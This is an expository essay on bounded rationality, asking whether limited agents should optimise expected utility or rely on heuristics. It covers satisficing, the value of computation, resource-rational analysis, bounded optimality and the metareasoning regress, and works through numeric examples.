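# Should limited agents optimise their goals or rely on heuristics?

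## What does it mean to optimise, and why can't a limited agent always do it?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, among actions with uncertain results. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. Economists and philosophers built much of the theory around an agent who optimises, which means choosing the available action with the highest expected utility (explained below). Real agents have limited time, memory, information and computing power, and they often rely on heuristics, which are rules for judging or choosing that ignore some of the available information or skip some of the inferences it allows. A shopper who buys whatever brand she bought last time is following a heuristic. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether she falls short of rationality or acts sensibly,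 given the time and effort that thinking takes. Much of that disagreement depends on what it means to optimise.

### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Decision theorists today mostly treat it as a measure of preference, so it need not track pleasure or self-interest: someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners assigns the gift the higher utility. The expected utility of an action is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, summed:

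$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Her utility is 5 if she carries the umbrella and stays dry, 0 if she gets wet, and 10 if she stays dry without it. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

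For this calculation, the walker needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just how they rank, and she needs a probability for rain. Suppose the three values are 4 for dry with the umbrella, 2 for wet and 8 for dry with free hands. The ranking is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected value of 4 and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

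### A standard and a procedure

People use "choose the action with the highest expected utility" both as a standard for judging actions and as a procedure for choosing them. An action meets the standard if no other available action had a higher expected utility. An observer can judge this afterwards, and the agent need not have calculated anything, so she can meet the standard through habit or luck. To follow the procedure, the agent lists every available action and its possible outcomes, assigns probabilities and utilities to the outcomes, then calculates and compares the expected utility of each action. An agent who starts this procedure can still fail the standard, for instance by missing the last train while she is calculating.

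The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares expected utility theory with arithmetic. Peano's axioms, a few basic statements about the whole numbers, set the standard for a correct sum, but nobody would use them to teach a child to add. Economists also use expected utility to predict behaviour. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a model in which people behave as if they maximised utility is a good model if it predicts well, whether or not people actually maximise. Even if this argument works, it gives no support to calculating expected utility as a method for making decisions.

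The early critics also mostly objected to optimising as a procedure. I. J. Good, a British statistician, called maximising expected utility the ordinary principle of rationality, and observed in 1952 that its rules take time and effort to apply. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, saw the same difficulty. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute that digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to account for such costs, but he suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, though he could not prove it.

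### What blocks the calculation

The most obvious obstacle to optimising is the number of possible futures. Chess is a clear example because it involves no chance or hidden information. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, goes through the 1950 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black can be played in roughly 1,000 ways. A typical game has about 40 such pairs, which gives $1{,}000^{40}$, or $10^{120}$, lines of play. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. The figure is actually nearer $10^{106}$ years, since a year has about $3 \times 10^{13}$ microseconds. Hsu estimates that today's hardware is about $10^8$ times faster, which makes no practical difference.

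Everyday problems grow in the same way. A delivery driver with 15 stops can put them in about 1.3 trillion different orders, and a sixteenth stop multiplies that by 16. Good algorithms avoid checking every order, but nobody knows one that is sure to find the shortest route and stays fast as the list gets longer. Even keeping one's own beliefs consistent is out of reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* takes from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak the case of a person with 140 logically independent beliefs, who would have about 1.4 × $10^{42}$ combinations to check, some 20 billion years' work for a very fast supercomputer. (The entry calls these "pairs", but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The large figure is $2^{140}$, the number of ways of marking each belief true or false.)

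Missing information is a different obstacle, because more computing power does not remove it. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, distinguish risk, ambiguity and uncertainty, which people tend to conflate. Under risk, the agent knows every possible outcome and its probability, as at a roulette table. Under ambiguity, she knows the outcomes but not their probabilities. Under uncertainty, as they use the word, she cannot list all the possible outcomes. Savage's example was planning a picnic, and he held that nobody should apply expected utility theory to it. The theory's formula sums over the full set of outcomes, which the picnicker doesn't know.

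Optimising also takes time. People can hold only a few items in mind at once (George Miller estimated about seven in 1956, and later work suggests perhaps four), so even a modest comparison takes a while. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) imagines a shopper in front of a shelf full of artisanal vinegars. She could find a decent bottle at once, but she might need half an hour to be sure of finding the best one, and it wouldn't be better by enough to justify the extra time.

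### Simon's proposal

Most of this literature descends from Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon wanted to replace the "global rationality" of economic theory with something that creatures with limited knowledge and computing capacity could manage. A globally rational agent must foresee the exact nature of every outcome, put a definite value on each, rank them all consistently, and know either what will follow from each action or how probable each result is. Simon saw no evidence that people do any of this when they make complex choices. He granted that the unconscious might be better at it than the conscious mind, and he acknowledged that his alternative rested on casual observation.

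His model begins by sorting outcomes into broad categories of value. Someone selling a house might treat any price of at least $15,000 as satisfactory and anything lower as unsatisfactory, and make no finer distinctions. The agent then works backwards from the goal. She picks a set of satisfactory outcomes and looks for an action whose possible outcomes all fall within it, gathering only information that bears on reaching that set.

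A chess player works this way when he looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position, tests it against his opponent's replies, and drops it if one of them spoils the plan. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allowed about $10^{24}$ legal sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100. Two positions are weak evidence of how well the method works in general.

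When several things matter, the agent sets a separate minimum for each. Simon's example is a person comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. She looks at the options one at a time and takes the first that meets every minimum. She doesn't need an exchange rate between climate and salary, which she would need to calculate utility. Each minimum, which psychologists call an aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A more persistent searcher may keep her standards and widen the search instead. This whole strategy is now called satisficing.

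Simon himself raised the natural objection to satisficing, which is that if offers of $16,000 and $25,000 for a house are both satisfactory, any sensible seller prefers the second. His main reply was that offers usually arrive in sequence, so the seller has to accept or refuse one before she sees the next. She therefore needs a good acceptance price. In an appendix, he showed that the best acceptance price for today equals the sale price she can expect if she refuses today and sets her price optimally from tomorrow on. A satisficer who uses that price is optimising, but to compute it she needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts her price until she accepts one.

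### The hotel room six miles away

Thorstad uses an example to show what satisficing gives up. A woman is booking a hotel for a conference. She wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of the venue, has at least three stars and comes with a continental breakfast. She goes through the listings one by one and will book the first room that meets all four requirements. Early on she finds a $100 room that exceeds most of them and belongs to a first-rate rewards programme, but she rejects it because it is six miles away. She ends up in a room that barely meets her requirements, at the top of her price range.

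The example brings out three blind spots in the rule:

- **Thresholds.** A room at $149, one at $100 and one at $1 all count the same, because each is under $150.
- **Ignored goods.** The rewards programme has no effect on her choice, since she set no requirement for it.
- **No trade-offs.** A saving of $50 cannot make up for an extra mile. Nor will she take a room without breakfast, even if the difference in price would buy the best breakfast in town.

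In most versions of the story, the room she booked has a lower expected utility than the room she turned down, and she would probably agree if she saw the two side by side. (Thorstad allows for exceptions, such as a booking site that arranges its listings to profit from people who shop this way.) Her action therefore fails the standard, but satisficing may still have been a good way for her to choose, because comparing every room in the city on every feature would have taken her an evening.

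Scholars disagree about how to describe this. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation isn't worth the effort, it is rational to be irrational. In 1976, Simon called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, which would make the booking rational. Thorstad considers the booking irrational but the way she arrived at it rational.

Thorstad supports the split with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would waste a lot of effort, so a sensible policy about when to check will miss some mistakes. If a sensible policy made every answer it produced rational, "10 cents" would be a rational answer, which is hard to accept. A follower of Simon could reply that the quick guess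 was never appropriate deliberation. This reply avoids calling the guess rational, but it requires judging the guess separately from the policy that allowed it, which is most of what Thorstad wants.

Lowering the standard from best to good enough does not help either. The philosopher Michael Slote defended the view that an action is right if it is good enough. He described a home-seller who asks a satisfactory price although she could get more with no delay or added risk. The case for satisficing as a procedure depends on what it saves, and here it saves her nothing. She is just turning down money, and it is hard to see what could make that rational.

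Thorstad gives three reasons why rational agents often use heuristics. First, heuristics save effort, and often strike a better balance than full calculation between the quality of a decision and the effort of making it. Second, full calculation is sometimes beyond our abilities, and nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do. Third, in some settings simple rules reliably do better than complex ones, even if we ignore the effort they save.

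### Two readings of heuristics

Psychologists have drawn opposite conclusions from the same habits of thought. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran experiments in which people's quick judgements departed from the answers of logic and probability theory, and their programme became known as "heuristics and biases". In one problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a night-time accident was Blue. People most often put the probability that it was Blue at 0.8, which is the witness's accuracy, and ignored how rare Blue cabs are. The probability that the cab was Blue and the witness identified it correctly is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and the probability that it was Green and the witness mistook it for Blue is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. Given the witness's report,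 the probability that the cab was Blue is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 0.41.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, accepts that heuristics are biased but denies that a bias is always an error. He asks how well a rule performs in the surroundings where people use it. He and others have also shown that some of the classic errors become less common when the question is reworded. In Kahneman and Tversky's "Linda" problem, people read a sketch of a politically engaged woman and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Asking which is more frequent instead cut the share of people making the error from 77% to 27%.

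Artinger and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, present Simon as supporting their side. They say he studied choices where the assumptions of standard economics fail, while Kahneman and Tversky took those assumptions to hold and blamed the chooser. This is one side's account. Kahneman and Tversky thought the dispute was largely about words, and researchers in their tradition also describe heuristics as sensible procedures that sometimes go wrong. The two sides still differ over how to judge people's choices. The cab problem supplies every number needed to calculate an answer, so people's answers can be compared with that figure, although some critics dispute even that one. Savage's picnic has no such figure, so the only way to judge a heuristic there is to compare its results with those of its rivals.

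## How can the cost of thinking be weighed against its benefit?

Thinking longer is worthwhile when it improves the decision by more than it costs. Someone who expresses the improvement and the cost in the same units, such as dollars, can often compare them with a rough calculation.

### Two phone plans

Suppose a woman has to choose between two phone plans. One would cost her $40 less over the life of the contract, but she doesn't know which. Using her rule of thumb, which is to take the plan with the lower monthly charge, she would pick the cheaper plan 80% of the time. She could instead spend two hours checking both plans against her old bills and find the cheaper one 98% of the time. She values her time at $15 an hour.

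Comparing the plans raises her chance of getting the better one by 18 percentage points, which gains her 0.18 × $40 = $7.20 on average, but it costs her $30 of time. She should follow the rule of thumb, which leaves her $22.80 better off on average.

By the same calculation, if the options differ by $D$, comparing is worthwhile when $0.18 \times D$ is more than $30, so the break-even difference is about $167. If she is choosing between two mortgages that differ by $6,000, and the two methods are as accurate as before, comparing gains her $1,080 and would be worth doing even if it took 70 hours.

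She can't know the exact difference before she compares, so she has to go by the average difference in choices of this kind. If nine pairs of plans in ten differ by $40 and the tenth differs by $1,000, the average is $136. Comparing then gains her $24.48, and the rule of thumb still wins. (This assumes that her rule is no better at spotting large differences than small ones. If it is better, the case for comparing is weaker still.)

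In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, Horvitz (2013) discussed computer programs that help doctors with diagnosis. He argued that under time pressure, a heuristic can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even if its answer is sure to be imperfect. He separated the value of the information a program produces from the costs of producing it, which include delay and the doctor's difficulty in following the program's reasoning. He allowed that the value and the costs may depend on each other, and that subtracting one from the other is then too simple. For example, a patient may get worse while the program runs, and the treatment it recommends may then do less good.

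### The value of one more step

The phone example treats the comparison as a single block of two hours, but most thinking comes in steps, and the thinker can stop after any of them. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a rule for when to stop in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. Their rule assigns each possible step a value of computation, which Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, define in a way that comes to this:

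$$VOC(c,b) = \mathbb{E}[U(b')] - U(b) - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]$$

Here $c$ is the next step of thought and $b$ is what the agent believes now. $U(b)$ is the expected utility of stopping now and taking the action that looks best given $b$. $b'$ is what she will believe when she stops thinking, if she takes step $c$ and then chooses any further steps in the best way. The cost covers $c$ and any later steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything she might find out. The rule is to take the step with the highest value of computation, and to stop and act when no step has a value above zero.

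By this rule, information is worth getting only if it might change what the agent does. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three options. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The agent already knows what option C is worth, and she can learn the true values of A and B at a cost of 0.2 each.

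If C is worth 0, her best choice without checking is B, which averages 1. Checking B alone can't change that, since even 0.25 is better than C or the average for A. Checking A improves her result by 0.25 on average, slightly more than the check costs, because she has a half chance of finding that A is worth 1.5. If C is worth 1, she does better to check B, which improves her result by 0.375 on average because she can switch to C if B is worth only 0.25. A and B are the same in both cases, so an agent can't decide which option to think about by looking at each one separately.

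Hay and colleagues also prove that, under the best policy, the average number of thinking steps is never more than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. Perfect information about the phone plans would raise the woman's accuracy from 80% to 100%, which is worth $8. At $15 an hour, she would therefore spend at most 32 minutes on average choosing between them under the best policy.

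### Thinking as a sequence of choices

To find the best policy, researchers treat thinking as a sequence of choices. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent who acts in stages. At each stage she is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward or penalty, and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on her current state and action.

In a *metalevel* Markov decision process, the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are steps of thought. Each step has a cost and may change her beliefs. One action ends the thinking, and she then takes whichever real action looks best. In this model, a heuristic is a rule for choosing the next step of thought, or stopping, based on her current beliefs. The best heuristic gives the highest expected reward after subtracting the costs of thinking.

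Callaway and colleagues use a forecasting problem small enough to solve by hand, in which an agent has to predict whether a stock will rise or fall. Say she wins $100 if she is right and loses $100 if she is wrong. Each step of deliberation gives her one clue, pointing up or down. If she starts with no leaning, then after $u$ clues pointing up and $d$ pointing down, she puts the probability of a rise at $(u+1)/(u+d+2)$.

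Without any clues, she has a 50% chance of being right and her expected winnings are $0. One clue raises her chance to 2/3 and her expected winnings to $33.33. The second clue has a 2/3 chance of agreeing with the first. If it agrees, her chance of being right rises to 3/4 and her expected winnings to $50. If it disagrees, they fall back to 50% and $0. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, her expected winnings are still $33.33, so the second clue on its own adds nothing to them.

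Someone who looks only one step ahead would therefore stop after the first clue, even if clues cost a cent each. But when the first two clues disagree, a third raises her expected winnings from $0 to $20. This happens one time in three, so planning to buy a second clue, and a third only if the first two disagree, adds $6.67 to her expected winnings. The plan uses one and a third extra clues on average, so it is worthwhile if a clue costs less than $5.

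The best heuristic thus depends on the price of a clue:

- **From $5 to $33.33:** get one clue and follow it.
- **From about $4.08 to $5:** get two clues. If they disagree, get a third and go with the majority.
- **Below $4.08:** keep going for longer when the clues are close to evenly split.

In the first price range, no forecasting strategy does better than asking one person and following their advice.

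Looking only one step ahead is a popular shortcut because the full calculation quickly becomes enormous. Callaway and colleagues measured how much the shortcut loses on the forecasting problem. They built a program that estimates the value of a step from the value of stopping right after it and the value of perfect information, since the true value lies between the two. The program learned by trial and error how much weight to give each. On average it scored 20.3% better than the one-step shortcut, and it was never more than about 5% below the best possible policy.

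Hay and colleagues derive a different stopping rule for a choice between a familiar action and an unfamiliar one. The familiar action succeeds with probability $q$, a success is worth 1, and the agent can simulate the unfamiliar action at a cost of $c$ per run. If she initially considers every success rate for the unfamiliar action equally likely, the best policy never uses more than $q(1-q)/c - 3$ runs. With $c$ at 0.01, she should run at most 22 simulations if the familiar action works half the time, and at most 6 if it works 90% of the time. If it works 97% of the time, she shouldn't simulate at all.

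Some problems have no such cap. Suppose the familiar action succeeds half the time, and the unfamiliar one is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds. One simulated success and one simulated failure then cancel out, leaving the agent with the beliefs she started with. The chance that two runs cancel is 4/9 (Hay and colleagues say 1/3, which seems to be a slip). At a cost of 0.005 per run, the best policy is to keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 runs on average, but cancelling results can prolong it past any limit. A sensible agent's thinking will therefore sometimes cost more in total than the decision was worth. She can't recover past costs by stopping, so at each point she considers only the cost and benefit of further thinking.

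Everyday choices usually involve options with several features. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, illustrate a good strategy for such choices with an investor who cares most about returns, then about how long her money is locked in, then about charges. She looks at returns first. One product offers 5% to 6% and another 17% to 19%, so she checks the second one's lock-in period and charges, finds them acceptable and buys it without examining the rest of the list. Researchers usually have to find strategies for problems of this size by having a computer try many of them. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, reports that such a search, applied to choices among gambles, found a heuristic that nobody had described before and that people appear to use very often.

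### Resource rationality

Psychologists have used the same trade-off to study how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a person to use in a given situation as

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B}\Big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)]\Big)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $h$ is a heuristic, or any other strategy for deciding. $H_B$ is the set of strategies that the person's brain, $B$, is able to run, and $h^*$ is the best of them.
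- $u(\text{result})$ is the utility of the decision or judgement that the strategy leads to.
- $t_h$ is how long the strategy takes, and $\rho$ stands for the mental resources it ties up in the meantime, such as attention.
- $\lambda$ is what a unit of those resources would be worth, per unit of time, if the person used it for something else.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is again an average. It depends on the strategy, the brain, the environment, and what the person has seen and believes at the start.

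For the phone plans, $H_B$ contains the rule of thumb and the two-hour comparison. If getting the better plan is worth $40, the rule of thumb scores 0.8 × $40 = $32, assuming it costs nothing to use. The comparison scores 0.98 × $40 − $30 = $9.20. A method that always found the better plan instantly would score $40, but it isn't in $H_B$ because no brain can run it.

Satisficing can also be the best policy under this definition. Lieder and Griffiths cite the economist Andrew Caplin and his colleagues, who showed in 2011 that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is optimal for certain problems where information is costly.

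Lieder and Griffiths argue that people hardly ever solve the formula themselves. They suggest that evolution, growing up and learning from experience have already found reasonable strategies for most of our decisions, and that people simply use them. This is their reply to the worry that the formula may seem to require more calculating and to threaten a regress, since working out the best strategy also takes thought. They contrast their theory with the economist George Stigler's, which in 1961 described shoppers weighing the time it takes to collect another price against the money it might save. A shopper who did this properly would have a harder problem than the one she began with.

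These processes work from limited experience, so a strategy that served someone well in the past may not suit her current situation. Lieder and Griffiths therefore give a second version of the formula, which averages over all the environments consistent with the person's experience and evolutionary history. They don't expect people to meet even this standard perfectly.

### From single acts to whole programs

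Computer scientists had reached a similar idea earlier, while asking what the designer of an intelligent machine should aim for. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian identified a problem with each existing answer. One answer was a machine that does the best thing at every instant, but no machine can choose fast enough to do that except in trivial environments. Another was a machine that eventually works out what would have been best when it started, but a chess program of that kind might find the right move $10^{50}$ times too late. A third was a machine that picks the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, but finding that combination is often harder than solving the original problem.

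They proposed judging the whole program that produces the machine's decisions. A program is bounded optimal if it does at least as well as any other program that the same machine could run:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

$M$ is the machine, $L_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $V(l,M,E)$ is how well program $l$ does on average when $M$ runs it in environment $E$. Thinking time needs no separate term, because a slow program acts late and gets worse results. Some program always meets the standard, because the machine can run only a finite number of programs and at least one must do as well as any other. Russell and Subramanian also argue that programs are the right thing to judge, because a designer chooses the program rather than each of the machine's actions.

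Suppose that some of a hundred purchases are choices between phone plans that differ by $40, and the rest are between mortgages that differ by $6,000. Comparing always takes two hours, and the accuracies stay at 80% and 98%. The table gives the expected loss for three programs, including the money lost through wrong choices and the time spent.

| Program | 95 phone plans, 5 mortgages | 99 phone plans, 1 mortgage |
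|---|---|---|
| Always use the rule of thumb | $6,760 | $1,992 |
| Always compare | $3,676 | $3,199 |
| Compare only for mortgages | $1,510 | $942 |

The third program is best in both cases, and it requires only that the agent can tell a mortgage from a phone plan. An agent who couldn't do that would have to treat every purchase alike. She should always compare if five purchases in a hundred are mortgages, and never compare if only one is. When only one is, using the rule of thumb for that mortgage is a poor decision considered alone, with an expected loss of $1,200, but it follows from the better of the two programs she can run.

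Choosing among programs can also change what counts as a sensible act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a fixed number of rounds and have unlimited powers of reasoning, the only stable outcome is betrayal throughout. Both would betray in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players who must choose simple machines to play for them. As long as each machine's number of internal states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds, there is also a stable outcome in which the machines cooperate in almost every round.

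Finding a bounded-optimal program can still be very hard for the designer. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct one for a simple class of machines, and illustrate the method with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. Which program is bounded-optimal also depends heavily on the environment. The table shows that four extra mortgages in a hundred purchases can reverse the ranking of two programs, so a designer who misjudges what her machine will face may build the wrong one.

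### Can the theory explain any behaviour at all?

Designers can measure how long a program takes to run, but psychologists can't directly measure the mental cost of a minute's concentration. This leads to the most serious objection to resource rationality as an account of people. Even a strategy that looks foolish counts as the best a person can do if every better one would take her too much effort. A researcher who is free to choose the costs after seeing the behaviour can therefore make almost anything look rational.

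For example, suppose a man spends two hours comparing phone plans that differ by $40. The comparison gains him $7.20, so it makes sense if he values his time at less than $3.60 an hour. His sister doesn't compare mortgages that differ by $6,000. Two hours of comparing would have gained her $1,080, so skipping it makes sense if it would have cost her more than $540 an hour. We can call both of them rational by assuming these hourly costs, so the theory doesn't explain either choice.

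Besides the cost of thinking, a researcher can adjust her assumptions about which strategies a person is able to use and what environment they are suited to. In the method that Lieder and Griffiths recommend, she describes the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, sets out the available strategies and their costs, works out the best one, and compares its predictions with what people do. If they differ substantially, she revises her assumptions and tries again. Most science proceeds this way, but the method leaves room to adjust the costs until the person looks rational.

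Defenders answer that researchers should measure or fix the cost of thinking before they make predictions. If one person compared phone plans but skipped comparing mortgages, no single price of time could explain both choices, because it would have to be below $3.60 and above $540. Defenders would then have to count at least one of the choices as a mistake, or use separate evidence to explain why thinking about mortgages is at least 150 times as costly to him as thinking about phone plans. In an experiment, a researcher can set part of the cost by charging people for each piece of information or by paying them according to how much they get right per minute.

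Researchers who fix the costs this way find that people fall short of the optimum, so the theory does not count all behaviour as rational. Lieder and Griffiths report that people making simple visual judgements gather more evidence than would earn them the most per minute. In his dissertation, Lieder estimates that human decision-making is at most 88% as resource-rational as it could be.

In *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023) used a model of people's limited planning, based on earlier data, to predict which intermediate goal would help them most. Players of their computer game manage a farm and try to bring five quantities close to target values in 20 steps. A model that plans only one step ahead had best described the largest share of players in an earlier study. Singhi and colleagues ran this model with many possible intermediate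 goals, and the most helpful was to deal first with crowding, which grows out of control if left alone. This goal raised the simulated players' average score from 0.069 to 0.696. In a preregistered online experiment with 441 people, the same goal also improved performance.

This prediction could have failed, so its success supports the claim that people plan only a short way ahead in this game. It gives much less support to the claim that doing so is the best use of their minds, because the intermediate goal would help any short-sighted player, whether or not looking further ahead would have been worth the effort. The earlier players managed the same kind of farm, so the result doesn't show that limits measured in one task carry over to another.

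Fixing the cost in advance works best when the cost is money or time, and less well when it is mental effort, which researchers usually have to infer from behaviour. Someone who does badly at a task may have a poor strategy, or a good strategy but very little working memory, and her results may look the same either way. Estimating her limits in a separate task helps to distinguish the two explanations, if those limits are the same in both tasks.

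Lieder and Griffiths say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they describe their approach mainly as a way of generating precise hypotheses about the mind. For that purpose, a model that people fail to match is still useful, because researchers can use the mismatch to decide where to look next. But Lieder and Griffiths also call the best use of limited resources a realistic standard for judging how people think. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds the first use convincing but not the second. The second requires much stronger evidence. A critic who says that a person ought to have thought harder about her mortgage has to know what she would have given up to do so, and can't infer that from the fact that she didn't.

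## Does deciding how much to think start an endless regress?

Deciding whether a decision deserves an hour's thought also takes thought, and a careful person might wonder how long to think about that. Philosophers and economists call this the regress problem. Thorstad illustrates it with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She could simply pick a sum, or she could first choose a method for settling on one, such as copying a colleague, saving a tenth of her income or building a spreadsheet. These methods differ in the time and effort they take and in the quality of their results, so she has to choose among them. She could do that by habit, by asking a friend or by listing each method's strengths, but then she has to choose among those too, and so on at every level.

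In practice, people stop after a level or two. It is hard to explain why stopping there is rational, when one more level might have shown that stopping was a mistake.

The regress also threatens theories that explain imperfect choices by the cost of making better ones. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks why someone who chooses her actions imperfectly, because better choices cost too much, would choose her methods perfectly. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put the objection in symbols. An agent with unlimited powers picks the plan $\pi$ with the highest utility $U(\pi)$. An agent who takes account of the cost of evaluating plans, $C(\pi)$, instead tries to solve

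$$\max_{\pi}\,\big\{U(\pi) - C(\pi)\big\}$$

If we write $U'(\pi)$ for the difference, her task is to maximise $U'$, which has the same form as the task she was trying to avoid. Searching for the maximum of $U'$ also uses resources, which the formula doesn't include. Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for the resources its own thinking uses. They accept that metareasoning can be useful but deny that it solves the problem of limited rationality.

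### How hard is the higher problem?

The regress would do little harm if each problem were much easier than the one below it. Suppose the saver spends an hour choosing a sum, a minute choosing her method, a second choosing how to choose it, and so on, with each level taking a sixtieth as long as the one before. Even an endless series of levels would take her only about 61 minutes. If each level took as long as the one before, she would never finish.

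Metareasoning, or deciding how much to think, is typically harder than the original problem, according to Ortega and colleagues. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that, for a common class of planning problems, the time needed for the best metareasoning is at most polynomial in the time the planning itself takes. It might grow as the square or the cube of the planning time, but not exponentially. That can still be too slow for an agent with little time. If planning took 1,000 steps and metareasoning took the square of that, metareasoning would take a million steps.

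Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), studied three tasks that most metareasoning systems face in some form. One of their examples is a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. The company has the next day's orders by midnight and needs its routes by 5 a.m. It already has usable routes, which a computer can improve. We can even suppose that the company knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any number of hours of computing. With five hours available, the best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, for a saving of 2.5. One more hour would change the whole plan, because the company would then do best to spend all six on the third city, for a saving of 4.

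Anyone can check every possibility for three cities, but with many cities the task is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, even if finding a proof is slow. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

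The company's task becomes easy if every extra hour in a city saves less than the hour before, because it can then give each hour to the city that gains most from it. Returns to computing tend to diminish, but usually not throughout, because many programs need a setup phase in which nothing improves. Conitzer and Sandholm also point out that their proof does not rule out methods that are fast when the numbers are not too large.

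They found no such easy solution for a robot that has to choose which of several options to investigate. That task is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if the robot can test each option only once and each option can only be worth −1, 0 or 1.

Their strongest result concerns the order in which to run tests. A robot has reached a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it should climb or jump only if it is certain what the gap is. It can check whether it is indoors, drop something into the gap and listen, or try to walk around the gap. Only the indoor check can identify the gap without another test, and it has an even chance of doing so if the gap is a staircase. A robot with time for one test should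 therefore run that check. With time for two, it should drop something first and choose the second test according to what it hears. This gives it an expected utility of 5/12, compared with 1/3 if it starts with either of the other tests. The best first test therefore depends on how many tests the robot has time to run.

This task is PSPACE-hard in its general form, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe some of these problems are harder than the NP-complete ones.

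All of these results concern the worst cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they did not intend them as an argument against metareasoning. A program can use a method that is approximate, or one that is usually fast. In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Sezener (2018) argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none at all, but that a little can do better than either. He compares this to training a neural network. Random changes to the network take little computation but work badly, while Newton's method uses a great deal to calculate the best local change at each step. Stochastic gradient descent takes many rougher steps for the same effort and often gets the best results. Sezener also reports that Hay and colleagues improved a standard search program by having it estimate the value of information only when it chose which first move to simulate. The program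 benefited from one level of metareasoning that took little computation, with no further level above it.

### A sensible method and a foolish act

An agent who stops early will sometimes do something foolish by following a sensible method. The satisficer who booked the worse hotel room is one example. Knight's remark that it can be rational to be irrational describes such cases, but it sounds like a contradiction.

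The bat-and-ball problem shows how a sensible method can go wrong. Thorstad cites experiments suggesting that people who answer "10 cents" are not merely careless. People took longer over such problems, and felt less sure of their answers, than with versions that have no tempting wrong answer, so they seem to have noticed the risk of a mistake. They also tend not to make the error when researchers change the numbers in the bat-and-ball problem. Their habit of trusting a quick answer may therefore work well for most sums of this kind.

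Suppose 5 of someone's 100 quick answers are wrong, each mistake costs her $2, and checking an answer takes 50 cents' worth of her time. Checking them all would cost $50 and save $10, so she should leave them unchecked. Now suppose one of the five mistakes is a $2 bet that the ball costs 10 cents. She loses the bet by following the right policy, even though she could have seen that she should refuse it by doing a few seconds of arithmetic.

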